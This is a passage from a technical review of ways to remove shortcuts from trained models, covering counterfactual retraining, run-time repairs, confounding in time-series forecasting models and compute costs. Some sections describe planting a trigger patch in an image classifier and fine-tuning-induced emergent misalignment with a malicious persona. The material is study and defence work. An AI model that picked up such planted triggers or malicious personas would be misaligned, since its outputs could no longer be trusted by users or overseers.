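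With 100 examples, CAPT lowered commonsense accuracy on PrOntoQA by 11 to 12 points. The drop stayed within 3%, the limit Gui and Ji state for such drops, only when training used most of the data. Mistakes in the conversion can't explain much of the drop with 100 examples, because the model reached 99.5% accuracy with the same conversion and more training. The model probably lost a shortcut that helps on familiar questions, where the right answer is usually the plausible one, and had to learn the deductions from very few examples.

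The gains on CLadder are harder to attribute to removing shortcuts. With reasoning, the ordinary model did as well on anti-sense questions as on commonsense ones, so there was little sign of a shortcut to remove. CAPT still added 7 to 9 points with 100 examples, but its advantage largely disappeared with 90% of the data. It seems to have made the task easier to learn from a small sample. GPT-4o remained ahead on CLadder's nonsense set, despite Gui and Ji's claim that 100 examples are enough to outperform larger models.

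### How much the rewritten input contributes

CAPT retrains the model and also rewrites every question the model later receives. To see what rewriting does without fine-tuning, Gui and Ji compared GPT models on the anti-sense and nonsense sets. Random strings should carry no associations, so results on the nonsense set show what a perfect replacement of events could achieve.

On PrOntoQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.3% on the anti-sense set and 78.0% on the nonsense set, and GPT-4o scored 67.0% and 78.3%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the nonsense strings lowered the score from 54.5% to 44.1%. Reasoning step by step gave much of the same benefit without rewriting. With it, GPT-4o scored 80.3% on the anti-sense set and 80.5% on the nonsense set. On CLadder, the nonsense strings made little difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when they answered directly.

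The paper doesn't test Qwen2.5-3B on rewritten questions without fine-tuning, but the ordinary fine-tuned models allow a rough comparison because they also did better on nonsense strings than on anti-sense events. With 100 examples and reasoning, the ordinary model scored 70.8% on anti-sense questions and 79.0% on nonsense ones, while CAPT scored 82.5% on anti-sense questions, so rewriting the questions alone might provide about 70% of CAPT's improvement. For models trained only on answers, the share is 44%. These estimates are rough because CAPT uses letters instead of random strings and its conversions may be imperfect, but they suggest that changing the input accounts for much of the improvement.

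### Correcting a model with a few counterexamples

CAPT has no condition with unchanged input, so it doesn't show how much retraining can achieve alone. Zhang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained the classifier normally, then continued training with a faint 4 × 4 pixel patch in the lower right corner of every automobile image.

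To measure reliance on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test images of other classes. This changed 33.5% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 1.2% before it was trained on images with the patch. Accuracy on automobiles without the patch was only 48.3%.

To correct the classifier, the researchers collected 10, 50 or 200 images. About half showed other classes with the patch added and the true label kept, which contradicts the rule that the patch means "automobile". The rest showed automobiles without the patch. The researchers trained the classifier on these images for five passes, mixing 5,000 older training images into each pass (replay) and penalizing outputs that differed too much from its earlier ones.

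The three controls were an update on the same images and labels without the patch, an update on random images, and no update. The table shows the flip rate after each update, calculated from the reported reductions. Without an update, the rate stays at 0.335.

| New images | Counterexamples | Same images, no patch | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
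| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 | 0.254 |

Further ordinary training reduced the reliance somewhat, probably because the classifier saw automobiles without the patch again. Increasing the number of ordinary images from 10 to 200 didn't reduce it further, but adding more counterexamples did. At 50 images, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main comparison, counterexamples lowered the flip rate by 0.146 more than the matched control (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.177). They lowered it more than the control in all five independently trained classifiers.

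Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5% with 50 counterexamples. The paper gives no corresponding figure for the controls, which also included ordinary automobiles, so it is unclear how much of the rise the counterexamples caused. The repair was incomplete. The flip rate of 0.101 was still about eight times that of the original classifier, and in a related experiment accuracy on automobiles had been about 90% before the patch appeared.

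The same updates did little harm to a classifier that had never seen the patch. No run lost more than 1 percentage point of overall accuracy. The update involved more training than the few new images alone, since the classifier also went through 25,000 replayed images.

### Removing a shortcut during fine-tuning without labels for it

Zhang and colleagues knew what to correct because they had placed the patch themselves. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to remove a shortcut that nobody has labelled. The shortcuts they study are properties of the training answers rather than the inputs. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They explain this as the model learning a malicious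 persona that accompanied every training example.

Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small update to each of the model's weight matrices:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the update ΔW to each matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the strongest component of ΔW, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u.
3. Discard the update and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ u vᵀ.

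The second round therefore minimises the ordinary loss under the constraint that uᵀWv stays at least approximately constant. Whatever the original model computed along these directions remains available, whereas the activation edits in the hiring study would remove it.

The method works only if the strongest component is the shortcut. The researchers prove that it approximately is under three assumptions: the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task spreads over many directions, and the shortcut's push is much stronger than the task's. With a large dataset, the alignment between the component they find and the true shortcut is at least

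1 − 2m / (a√r),

where a is the strength of the shortcut's average push, m that of the task's, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the shortcut is five times as strong and the task has 16 directions, the bound is 0.9. If they are equally strong and the task has four directions, it is 0 and guarantees nothing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested three cases. In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 4.0% to 0% counting only coherent answers, and from 59.1% to 0% counting all answers. The model still wrote vulnerable code, its intended task, on 92.3% of prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

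With GRASP, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 800 test questions, that is roughly 20 answers falling to four, so the exact ratio is uncertain. GRASP scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the training style. A rival method that edits activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but scored 2.85 on style, so neither method was better on both measures.

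The third case is closest to an accidental correlation. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model on financial posts from Reddit, selected so that 70% were right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. They also report that GRASP improved the financial advice, which scored 0.99 out of 5, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP only made the decline smaller.

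These results show that labels are not always necessary. They don't show how often the strongest component is a shortcut, because the researchers chose datasets where their assumptions were plausible. The researchers describe it as an advantage that the theorem guarantees nothing when the assumptions fail. Even then, the algorithm would suppress the strongest component, which might be part of the task. As the researchers suggest, someone would have to inspect that component first.

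### Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers

Some training methods may reduce reliance on shortcuts without being designed to. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to problems with known answers, a program checks the final answers, and training maximises the expected share that are correct. This method is a natural alternative to retraining with causal interventions, though it involves no intervention on a shortcut.

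Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way on maths problems. To measure reliance, they added one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem in MATH500, a standard benchmark. Their measure is the relative loss of accuracy,

(accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered problems) / accuracy on originals.

The relative loss in accuracy on the altered problems fell from 39% to about 17% after 2,000 training steps. If accuracy on the original problems stayed at 60%, accuracy on the altered ones would rise from 36.6% to about 49.8%.

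The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one. They used the same base model and problems for both. Distillation gave higher accuracy on the original problems but lower accuracy on the altered ones. This is better evidence than the fall over time, because it shows that a model that gets better at maths in general doesn't necessarily get better at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

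Another test in the same paper had more mixed results. The researchers added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong, and measured the share of its accuracy that the model lost.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 13.1% | 0% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 3.8% | 0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 3.1% | 1.9% |
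| Multiplication | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| Addition | 7.2% | 20.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the suggestion lost most of its effect on MATH500 and two of the logic tasks, but its effect on addition nearly tripled. The effect on addition also varied a lot during training and was 58.1% at the halfway point.

Fu and colleagues argue that the decline in reliance comes with a better causal structure. They count the tasks on which the model's answer depends significantly on its written reasoning but not significantly on the suggestion. Across stages of two training runs, changes in this count correlated at −0.68 with changes in the relative loss of accuracy (p = 0.065). This evidence is weak, although they call it robust, because it doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold and stages of the same run are not independent.

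Rewarding correct answers also does not necessarily remove a shortcut, because the reward reinforces any shortcut that leads to correct answers on the training problems.

### How retraining can fail

Retraining can fail when its causal assumptions are wrong. CAPT assumes that names and events never affect the answer. That is true of a logic puzzle, but a question about whether two medicines interact can't be answered once letters replace the medicines' names. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may suppress useful context. Similarly, if older patients really are more likely to have a disease, balancing the training data for age teaches the model to ignore a useful fact.

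Biased edits can cause a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose the editor leaves a slight trace in every biography it changes, such as unusually tidy punctuation. After counterfactual data augmentation, the 400 biographies look like this:

| Version | Attorneys | Paralegals |
|---|---|---|
| Original man | 95 | 5 |
| Original woman | 5 | 95 |
| Woman, edited from a man | 95 | 5 |
| Man, edited from a woman | 5 | 95 |

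Gender no longer predicts occupation overall, but gender and the trace together still do. A model can get 95% right by using gender as before when the trace is absent and reversing the association when it is present. On real biographies, this model relies on gender as much as before. Yet a test with the same editor gives a flip rate of 0, because the model predicts "attorney" for both a man's original biography and its edited version.

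A clue like this may be one reason the chest X-ray classifier retrained by Xing and colleagues improved much more on edited images than on real ones. Passing every training example through the editor twice, as RATE does, would put the trace in both versions and remove the clue. Testing on real examples from the rare groups would reveal the problem.

If the range of interventions is too narrow, the model can still learn another shortcut. When Gui and Ji assigned letters in alphabetical order instead of at random, the model learned faster at first but ended up performing significantly worse. They attribute this to new correlations between the letters and the answers.

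Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced GRASP's directions with ones from a probe trained on labelled answers. Of all answers, 1.0% were misaligned after one pass through the insecure code and 9.8% after a second. They suggest that the model had learned to encode the persona in other directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested their corrected classifier only with the patch it had learned to ignore, in the same corner and at the same strength. The classifier may be no less likely than before to use a different patch. Moving the patch to another corner or changing its size would show how far the correction extends.

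## Both routes tried on the same forecasting models

Few studies try both repairing a frozen model and retraining it. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested four forecasting models for answers distorted by a confounder, tried to repair one at run time, and then retrained it. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so its results need independent confirmation.

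The four models are Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5. All are time-series foundation models, meaning that after pretraining they can forecast a new series from its recent history (the context) without further training. Users can also supply other variables, including planned future values, such as a price or a dose.

### What-if queries and a hidden common cause

Suppose a shop has records of its weekly advertising and sales. It can estimate the effect of more advertising with a what-if query, which means using a model to forecast sales under the current plan and again with extra advertising, then taking the difference. The forecast should change with advertising, whereas the output in the biographies example should not depend on gender at all, so the question here is whether it changes by the right amount.

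If the shop advertises more when demand is already high, its records exaggerate the effect of advertising, because demand drives both. Bai simulates this situation with three equations, where Z is the confounder (demand), X the control variable (advertising) and Y the outcome (sales):

Z(t) = 0.6 Z(t−1) + noise

X(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + α Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + β X(t) + γ Z(t−1) + noise

The true immediate effect of one more unit of advertising is β, which is 1 in most of the experiments. The context is confounded when α is above 0, because demand then influences advertising, and randomised when α is 0, as if the shop had chosen its advertising without regard to demand.

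The model's effect estimate is the change in its forecast for the first step, divided by the change in X. The confounding gap compares two such estimates:

gap = (average estimate from confounded contexts) − (average estimate from randomised contexts).

The query and the true effect are the same in both, so a model that estimates the effect correctly has a gap of zero.

Bai compares the models with least-squares regression fitted to the same context. Suppose the records include past demand but not future demand. The regression learns β and γ correctly, but to forecast sales it has to estimate future demand from advertising. With α and γ both at 1, each extra unit of advertising in a confounded context raises the demand estimate by about 0.43. The estimated effect of advertising on sales is then about 1.43, compared with 1 in a randomised context. The regression wrongly treats the planned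 increase in advertising as evidence of high demand, much as the simulated participants studied by Lin and colleagues changed along with the experimental condition.

That guess is avoidable at the first step, because in the equations sales at that step depend on the last recorded value of demand, which is already in the context. An ideal forecaster with the demand records would therefore have no gap at the first step, so a model could do better than the regression. Bai describes the guess as a modelling choice for the reference.

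### Why a zero gap is not enough

A model that ignores advertising gives an estimated effect of 0 in every context, so its gap is also 0. TimesFM-2.5 does this when run without its add-on for extra variables. Bai therefore reports the gap together with the estimate from randomised contexts, which should equal the true effect.

The gap also provides little information if the available contexts hardly differ in confounding. On ETTh1, a standard dataset from an electricity transformer, the confounding that Bai could predict from each stretch of data was almost constant. Every model's gap was close to zero, but this was not evidence that the models' answers were causal.

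### What the audit found

The ordinary training objective makes confounded answers likely. A model that minimises forecasting error on recorded data learns what sales to expect when advertising is high, and in those records high advertising is a sign of high demand. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) independently point out in *CovNovBench* that current models predict outcomes as if someone had merely observed the planned values.

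For the main audit, Bai varied α and γ and gave each model 512 past steps. The table compares the models with least squares. The first column of figures covers the case where the model never sees the confounder, and gives the slope of the model's gap on the gap that theory predicts for regression. The false effect is the estimate in confounded contexts when the true effect is zero. The last column shows how much of the gap remains when the model also receives the confounder's future values.

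| Model | Gap relative to regression, confounder hidden | False effect | Gap left after supplying the confounder's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 0.47 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 0.44 | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 with add-on | 1.26 | 0.72 | 88% |

In randomised contexts, the false effects were all within 0.01 of zero, so the confounder must have caused the false effects in the confounded contexts. Least squares, the reference regression, also gives 0.42, so most of the false effect for Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 is no worse than the regression's. The figure for TabPFN-TS is more serious than it looks, because Bai measured it with the confounder's future values supplied, and regression gives 0 in that setting. The other models had only the confounder's past values.

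Three of the models had larger gaps than regression when the true effect was 1. According to Bai, this is because sales also depend on earlier sales, so advertising and sales become more strongly associated over time. A regression that leaves out earlier sales counts this accumulated association as part of the effect of current advertising. TimesFM's add-on is a regression of this kind, and the gaps of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 were between 0.94 and 1.17 times those of such a regression.

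A longer history helped little. When Chronos-2 had the confounder's past, quadrupling the context reduced its gap from 0.98 to 0.85 on the subset of settings that Bai used for this test. We would expect this from a confounder, because more data from the same shop only makes the estimate of the misleading association more precise.

Good forecasts did not imply good what-if answers either. On DoTime, an external benchmark of 12,150 simulated cases, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecast more accurately than every other method tested except one that was given the answer. But they got the direction of an intervention's effect right in only 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a simple regression that did not adjust for confounders.

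### Information that the models receive but do not fully use

If nobody records the confounder, a model may be unable to find the true effect. To distinguish this from a model failing to use the information it has, Bai built pairs of systems in which X and Y have the same joint distribution but X has a different effect on Y in each system. No method could distinguish the two systems in a pair without the confounder's future values. When given those values, least squares recovered the full difference between the two effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it, and TiRex-2 recovered 34%.

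The models failed in different ways when given the confounder's future values. Chronos-2 adjusted for the confounder only partly. TiRex-2 became less responsive to the control variable, and its average estimate in randomised contexts fell from 0.97 to 0.63, although the true effect was 1. Supplying a confounder can therefore make a what-if answer worse.

Bai also trained linear probes on the internal activations of these two models. The probes distinguished randomised contexts from confounded ones with 96% accuracy for Chronos-2 and 94% for TiRex-2. In confounded contexts, they explained 71% of the variation in the true effect for Chronos-2 and 86% for TiRex-2.

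The probes don't quite establish Bai's conclusion that the models represent the effect but output the association. The contexts included the confounder's past values, and simple regression statistics computed from the same data allowed almost perfect predictions. The activations may just preserve enough of the input for a probe trained on the right answers to learn to calculate the effect. The results do show that the network retains the information, which makes it more plausible that a little training could teach the model to use it.

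### The opposite error in engineering systems

Another single-author preprint, *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026), had tested three of the same models earlier in October. It used simulated engineering systems, such as oscillators and devices with friction. The inputs were random noise, so nothing confounded them with the output. Won changed the future input and compared the predicted change in output with the true change.

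Chronos-2 usually responded in the right direction, but its predicted effect was only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. On a simple oscillator, its error was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. A standard regression on past inputs and outputs had an error of 0.01.

These results fit Bai's, where Chronos-2 also responded too weakly in randomised contexts. It responded too strongly only when a confounder was present. The size of a response therefore can't show whether it is causal. A model that understates every effect could give roughly the right answer in a confounded context, because the understatement would partly cancel the exaggeration caused by the confounder.

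TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS responded clearly in Bai's tests but barely in Won's, probably because the systems differed. In Bai's equations, the control variable affects the outcome at the same step, which the models' default treatment of extra variables can capture. In Won's tests, an oscillator responds to its past inputs, which a regression on same-time values misses. When Won added 32 earlier values of the input as extra variables, TimesFM-2.5 responded at roughly the right strength, though still with large errors.

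### Repairs at run time

Bai tried three repairs on Chronos-2 that leave its 120 million parameters unchanged. Before running any of the models, Bai preregistered the criterion that a repair must at least halve the gap while raising ordinary forecasting error by no more than 5%.

- **Dither**, which Won had proposed, adds random noise to the recorded outcome and averages four forecasts. It reduced the gap by 6% when the model had only the confounder's past and by 34% when it also had the future.
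- **Randomised examples** add series from randomised systems to the input, in the hope that the model will learn from them how to treat the confounded one. With eight examples, the gap fell by 22% with the confounder's past but grew by 20% with its future.
- **A flag** in the input marks the planned values as an intervention. The gap fell by 4% in one case and grew by 13% in the other, which is unsurprising, since nothing in the model's training had given the flag a meaning.

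None of these came close to the criterion. Dither had worked much better for Won. It cut the error on the oscillator from 0.67 to 0.36 and helped on all six kinds of simulated system. But Won was correcting a response that was too weak. Noise in the outcome doesn't break the link between demand and advertising, so there is little reason to expect it to remove confounding.

The randomised examples also mainly corrected weak responses. With two examples, the average estimate rose from 0.75 to 0.90 in randomised contexts but did not change in confounded contexts.

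These three methods are only a small part of what someone could do to a frozen model. Bai did not try editing the activations, even though the probes had found a signal that separates randomised from confounded contexts. Setting that signal to its "randomised" value might make the model more confident in the wrong association, or it might reduce the gap, and finding out would require an experiment.

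### Post-training on simulated experiments

Bai then used the ordinary forecasting objective to train Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated series in which advertising was randomised. In these series the confounder affects the outcome but not advertising, so the model can no longer improve its forecasts by treating advertising as a sign of the confounder. Training took five to eight minutes on a laptop GPU.

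When Bai simulated series with only positive effects, the model learned to predict a positive effect, giving 0.24 in randomised contexts where the true effect was zero. Including zero and negative effects removed this error. Training only on series with the confounder's past cut the gap by 85% when the model was given just the past, but by 44% when it was also given the future, so the main version used half of each kind of series.

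That version cut the gap by 78% when the model had the confounder's past and by 82% when it also had the future. The improvement held under confounding stronger than any in the training data and in a nonlinear system, where the gap fell from 0.58 to 0.02 with the confounder's past. On DoTime, the share of correct directions rose only from 68% to 71%, still below the simple regression's share.

The training helped much less when the true effect was negative. With an effect of −1 and positive confounding, the gap fell by only 15% with the confounder's past and 44% with its future. The effect and the confounding push the outcome in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the model has to separate two influences that are hard to see in the data.

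### Forgetting and replay

The same training made Chronos-2 worse at ordinary forecasting. Bai measured this on 200 hourly series from M4, a forecasting competition, using the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). MASE divides the forecast's average error by that of a simple rule, such as repeating the value from the same hour on the previous day. The mean MASE rose by 47% and the median by 10%, so much of the increase in the mean probably came from a minority of series.

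Won had found the same kind of loss. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated engineering series took 26 minutes and brought its responses to between 0.83 and 0.96 times the true size, but raised its median MASE from 0.69 to 0.89. Mixing weekly M4 series into the training data raised it further, to 0.97, though only one run was done.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against such forgetting in language model training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model itself works as well when the original data are unavailable. Won's replay may have failed because weekly series from one competition are a poor substitute for Chronos-2's pretraining data.

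Bai tested this explanation with KernelSynth, a program that generates artificial series by combining random trends, cycles and noise. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) lists KernelSynth among the generators used for the model's synthetic pretraining data. The table shows several forms of post-training. The low-rank versions use LoRA, the fine-tuning method that GRASP also uses.

| Training of Chronos-2 | Gap, confounder's past | Gap, past and future | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
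|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no replay | −78% | −82% | +47% | +10% |
| All parameters, real series replayed | −67% | −70% | +32% | +23% |
| All parameters, KernelSynth replayed | −83% | −82% | +10% | +11% |
| Low-rank, no replay | −57% | −62% | +17% | +12% |
| Low-rank, KernelSynth replayed | −46% | −53% | +2% | +3% |
| Low-rank, higher learning rate, more replay | −52% | −61% | +1.4% | +2.9% |

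The last row gives the average results of three runs of the recipe Bai recommends. The recipe used 4,500 KernelSynth series and met the criterion in every run.

Bai concludes that the models lost forecasting skill because the pretraining data was absent, not because they were trained on interventions. The table supports a narrower claim. When all parameters were free to change, KernelSynth replay cut the mean loss of skill from 47% to 10%, but the median loss stayed at about 10%, so replay seems to have prevented the worst failures without helping the typical series. Both the mean and the median fell only when replay was combined with low-rank updates.

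It is also not certain that KernelSynth worked because it was part of the pretraining data. Its random combinations may be more varied than the daily M4 series that Bai used for comparison. Replaying equally varied series from a generator not used in Chronos-2's pretraining would separate these explanations.

The preregistration gives only limited protection here. Bai discloses that an evaluation bug first made the untreated model's MASE appear to be 6.8 instead of 0.72, which hid most of the loss in forecasting accuracy. Bai designed the successful recipes after correcting the bug. The criterion did not change, but Bai tried about 20 variants and measured the accuracy loss for all of them on M4-hourly. Testing on a second forecasting benchmark would show whether the loss is also small on other data.

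### What the cheap recipe leaves unrepaired

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a more accurate answer. The table shows Chronos-2's estimates when it has the confounder's past and the true effect is 1. It also shows the model's false effect in confounded contexts when the true effect is 0. The figures for the cheap recipe come from a single run.

| Version | Confounded context | Randomised context | Gap | False effect |
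|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| All parameters, no replay | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| All parameters, KernelSynth replayed | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Low-rank with replay (cheap recipe) | 1.46 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Least squares | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The cheap recipe reduced the gap between the confounded and randomised estimates by 0.52. Half of this came from the confounded estimate falling from 1.72 to 1.46, and half from the randomised estimate rising from 0.75 to 1.01. The second change is a real improvement, but it doesn't help a shop whose records are confounded. That shop's error fell from 0.72 to 0.46, or about 36%, while the gap fell by 54%.

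When advertising has no effect, the trained model still estimates an effect of 0.41, down from 0.47 before training. Bai acknowledges that the recipe brings Chronos-2 to about the level of ordinary regression, with some bias remaining. Training all the parameters removes more of this bias but harms forecasting much more.

Two other results suggest that training made the model worse at using a supplied confounder in some cases. When the confounder's future was supplied and the true effect was zero, the false effect rose from 0.16 to 0.23. In the test with matched pairs of systems, the share of the difference that Chronos-2 recovered fell from 75% to 61%. These results make it hard to treat the 61% reduction in the gap as evidence that the model adjusts better in general. The model may have learned a correction suited to the simulated family instead of a general method.

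Bai also tested Chronos-2 on two physical systems, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. A computer varies their settings at random, so the true effects can be estimated from all the data. Within a short stretch of data, two settings can still rise or fall together by chance, which creates temporary confounding.

Unlike in the simulations, the untreated model's response hardly varied with the confounding and was too weak in both tunnels, at 0.33 to 0.47 times the true effect in the wind tunnel and 0.56 to 0.84 times in the light tunnel. After the lightweight recipe, the response was still too weak in the wind tunnel (0.42 to 0.56) but too strong in the light tunnel (1.15 to 1.52).

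Bai reports errors for two arrangements of the wind tunnel and one of the light tunnel, each with the confounder hidden, with its past values provided, and with both its past and future values provided. Across these nine comparisons, the recipe lowered the typical error in one, left it unchanged in two and raised it in six. The recipe therefore has no demonstrated benefit for answering what-if questions about real equipment.

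Won's measured systems were also harder than the simulated ones. After fine-tuning, Chronos-2 was clearly less accurate than classical methods on three of the four and about as accurate on the fourth. On one electronic circuit, fine-tuning increased the error from 0.544 to 0.629, while a simple regression's error was 0.077. The circuit oscillated faster than any system in the training data, which explained part of the failure.

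Forecasts are also less accurate for new kinds of intervention. Pan and colleagues tested six forecasting models on planned values or treatments absent from a series' history, such as a higher dose than the patient had ever received. Forecasting error was higher than for familiar treatments in 52 of 54 comparisons. Bai's recipe also helped less with large changes. When the intervention was four times the usual size, the gap fell by only 34% with the confounder's past and 17% with its future.

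If the confounder was recorded, it might be better to estimate the effect with an adjusted regression and use the frozen model only for the baseline forecast. Won describes ThermoForce, a heating and ventilation control system that similarly keeps its forecasting model frozen and learns the response to the controls separately.

### Why text classifiers may differ

Retraining clearly beat the run-time repairs in Bai's simulations. With a frozen text classifier, however, averaging predictions over edited inputs sometimes came close to balanced training. A difference between the tasks could explain the different results.

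Averaging predictions over a man's and a woman's version of a biography removes all dependence on gender, as intended. But advertising has a real effect on sales. If the shop averaged its forecasts over several levels of advertising, changing the plan would no longer change the average, so every what-if answer would be zero. The confounding gap would also be zero, but only because the averaged forecasts would ignore advertising, which would make them useless for what-if questions.

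The two cases also differ in whether editing the input isolates the shortcut. Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, changing the gender shifts the classifier's log-odds by the same amount for every biography, and all of that shift is unwanted. When Chronos-2 predicts 1.72 more sales for one more unit of advertising, 1 is the real effect of advertising and 0.72 comes from demand. Any other change to advertising also mixes the two. Separating them requires information about demand, or data in which advertising did not depend on demand.

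A fine-tuned text classifier learns the association between gender and occupation from its training data, and the association is then fixed in its parameters, whereas a forecasting model estimates the association between advertising and sales anew from each context. A correction that suits one shop's records may therefore be wrong for another's.

Bai's result is more relevant to classifiers whose suspect feature, such as a patient's age, also carries legitimate evidence. If a hospital's records exaggerate a real difference in risk between age groups, averaging over ages would remove the real difference along with the exaggeration, so the user would need a way to estimate how much of the association to keep.

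## What each route costs and requires

Averaging over edited inputs takes extra compute on every query, while retraining takes a lot of compute once, so which uses less overall depends on how many queries the model will answer. Many people can't choose on compute alone, because they lack the access or the labelled data that some methods need.

| Method | Access to the model | Labelled data | Prior knowledge | One-off cost | Cost per query | Risk to other skills |
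|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test without repair | Text output | None | The feature to edit | Edits, and two queries per test input | None | None |
| Averaging with equal weights | Answer probabilities, or text output from repeated runs | None, or a few examples for recalibration | The shortcut and all its values | Building and checking an editor | One query per value, plus edits | None on queries that skip the averaging |
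| Averaging with likelihood-based weights | Probabilities of the input tokens as well | None, but a batch of unlabelled inputs | The shortcut and all its values | Building and checking an editor | One query per value, plus edits | As above, but wrong weights can harm the ranking |
| Editing activations | Activations at run time | Paired inputs or shortcut labels | The shortcut | Finding the direction or units | Almost none | Small in most tests, larger in some models |
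| Last-layer retraining | Activations and the last layer | Class and shortcut labels in every group | The shortcut | One pass through the network and a small fit | None | Limited to tasks that use this layer |
| Retraining on balanced or edited data | All weights | Class labels, plus shortcut labels or an editor | The shortcut | One or more training runs | None | Forgetting |
| Retraining on random values (CAPT) | All weights | Class labels for 100 examples or more | The kind of content to replace | Rewriting the data and training | One rewrite | Loss of useful context |

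Some edits take much more computation than others. In the maths task of Matton and colleagues, a program swapped one sentence, which takes almost none. For the biographies, Claude Opus made each edit and Sonnet judged it. If the edit failed, Opus corrected it once and Sonnet judged it again. Each edit therefore took two or four calls to large models, to help classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

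A run-time repair also has to be deployed with the model. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) notes that its own correction at inference leaves the underlying model still relying on the spurious features. Anyone who calls the model directly gets the shortcut back, but a user can also switch the repair off for a task in which the feature is relevant.

### The break-even point

For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Full fine-tuning on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, where D counts a token once for each time it is used in training.

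With two shortcut values, averaging adds one query per input. If the input has L tokens and the answer is short, this costs 2NL. The two methods have cost the same after Q queries when

2NL × Q = 6ND, so Q = 3D / L.

The model's size, N, cancels out. With D = 10 million training tokens and inputs of L = 500 tokens, the break-even point is 60,000 queries. If an editor the same size as the model has to read and rewrite each input, that adds 4NL to the compute per query. The extra compute per query triples, and the break-even point falls to D / L, or 20,000 queries.

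If the training inputs are as long as the inputs in use, D / L is the number of training examples times the number of passes. Matton and colleagues trained on 2,000 biographies for six passes, which gives 12,000 queries with an editor the same size as the classifier. Their test set had 582 biographies, and averaging would take less compute for that many. An editor with ten times as many parameters as the classifier would lower the 12,000 to about 1,700.

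The next table changes one assumption of the 10-million-token example at a time.

| Change | Break-even, edits by a program | Break-even, editor of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Low-rank training | 40,000 | 13,300 |
| 20 training runs instead of one | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
| The model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning per query | 15,000 | 10,000 |

Low-rank training saves only about a third of the operations in full fine-tuning, because it still has to propagate gradients back through the whole network. It saves more memory. Full fine-tuning of a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 24 GB for the weights, 24 GB for the gradients and 24 GB for the optimiser's running averages, even if the optimiser stores each average in one byte. Matton and colleagues used a 96 GB GPU for each run. Someone whose GPU can run the model but not train it can't use that GPU for retraining,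 regardless of the number of queries.

The row with 20 runs is not extreme, since Bai tried about 20 variants before settling on a recipe.

The compute needed also depends on where the edit falls, because a model can store and reuse its computations for the part of the text that two versions share. In the maths task, the opinion comes at the end, so the model might need to read only about ten new tokens for the second version. The break-even point for two values would then be around 3 million queries.

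These figures also omit the cost of labels and of checking the result. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 inputs, each in two versions, to test whether one concept, such as an applicant's religion, influenced a model's decisions. Stopping early saved about a third of the calls. Without early stopping, testing 20 concepts could take up to 100,000 queries, more than the 60,000 that would cost the same as retraining. In the hiring task, a language model proposed 257 concepts to test, and an automated judge rejected 167 of them beforehand because the edits changed other things that could affect the decision. For example, a longer résumé usually also listed more achievements.

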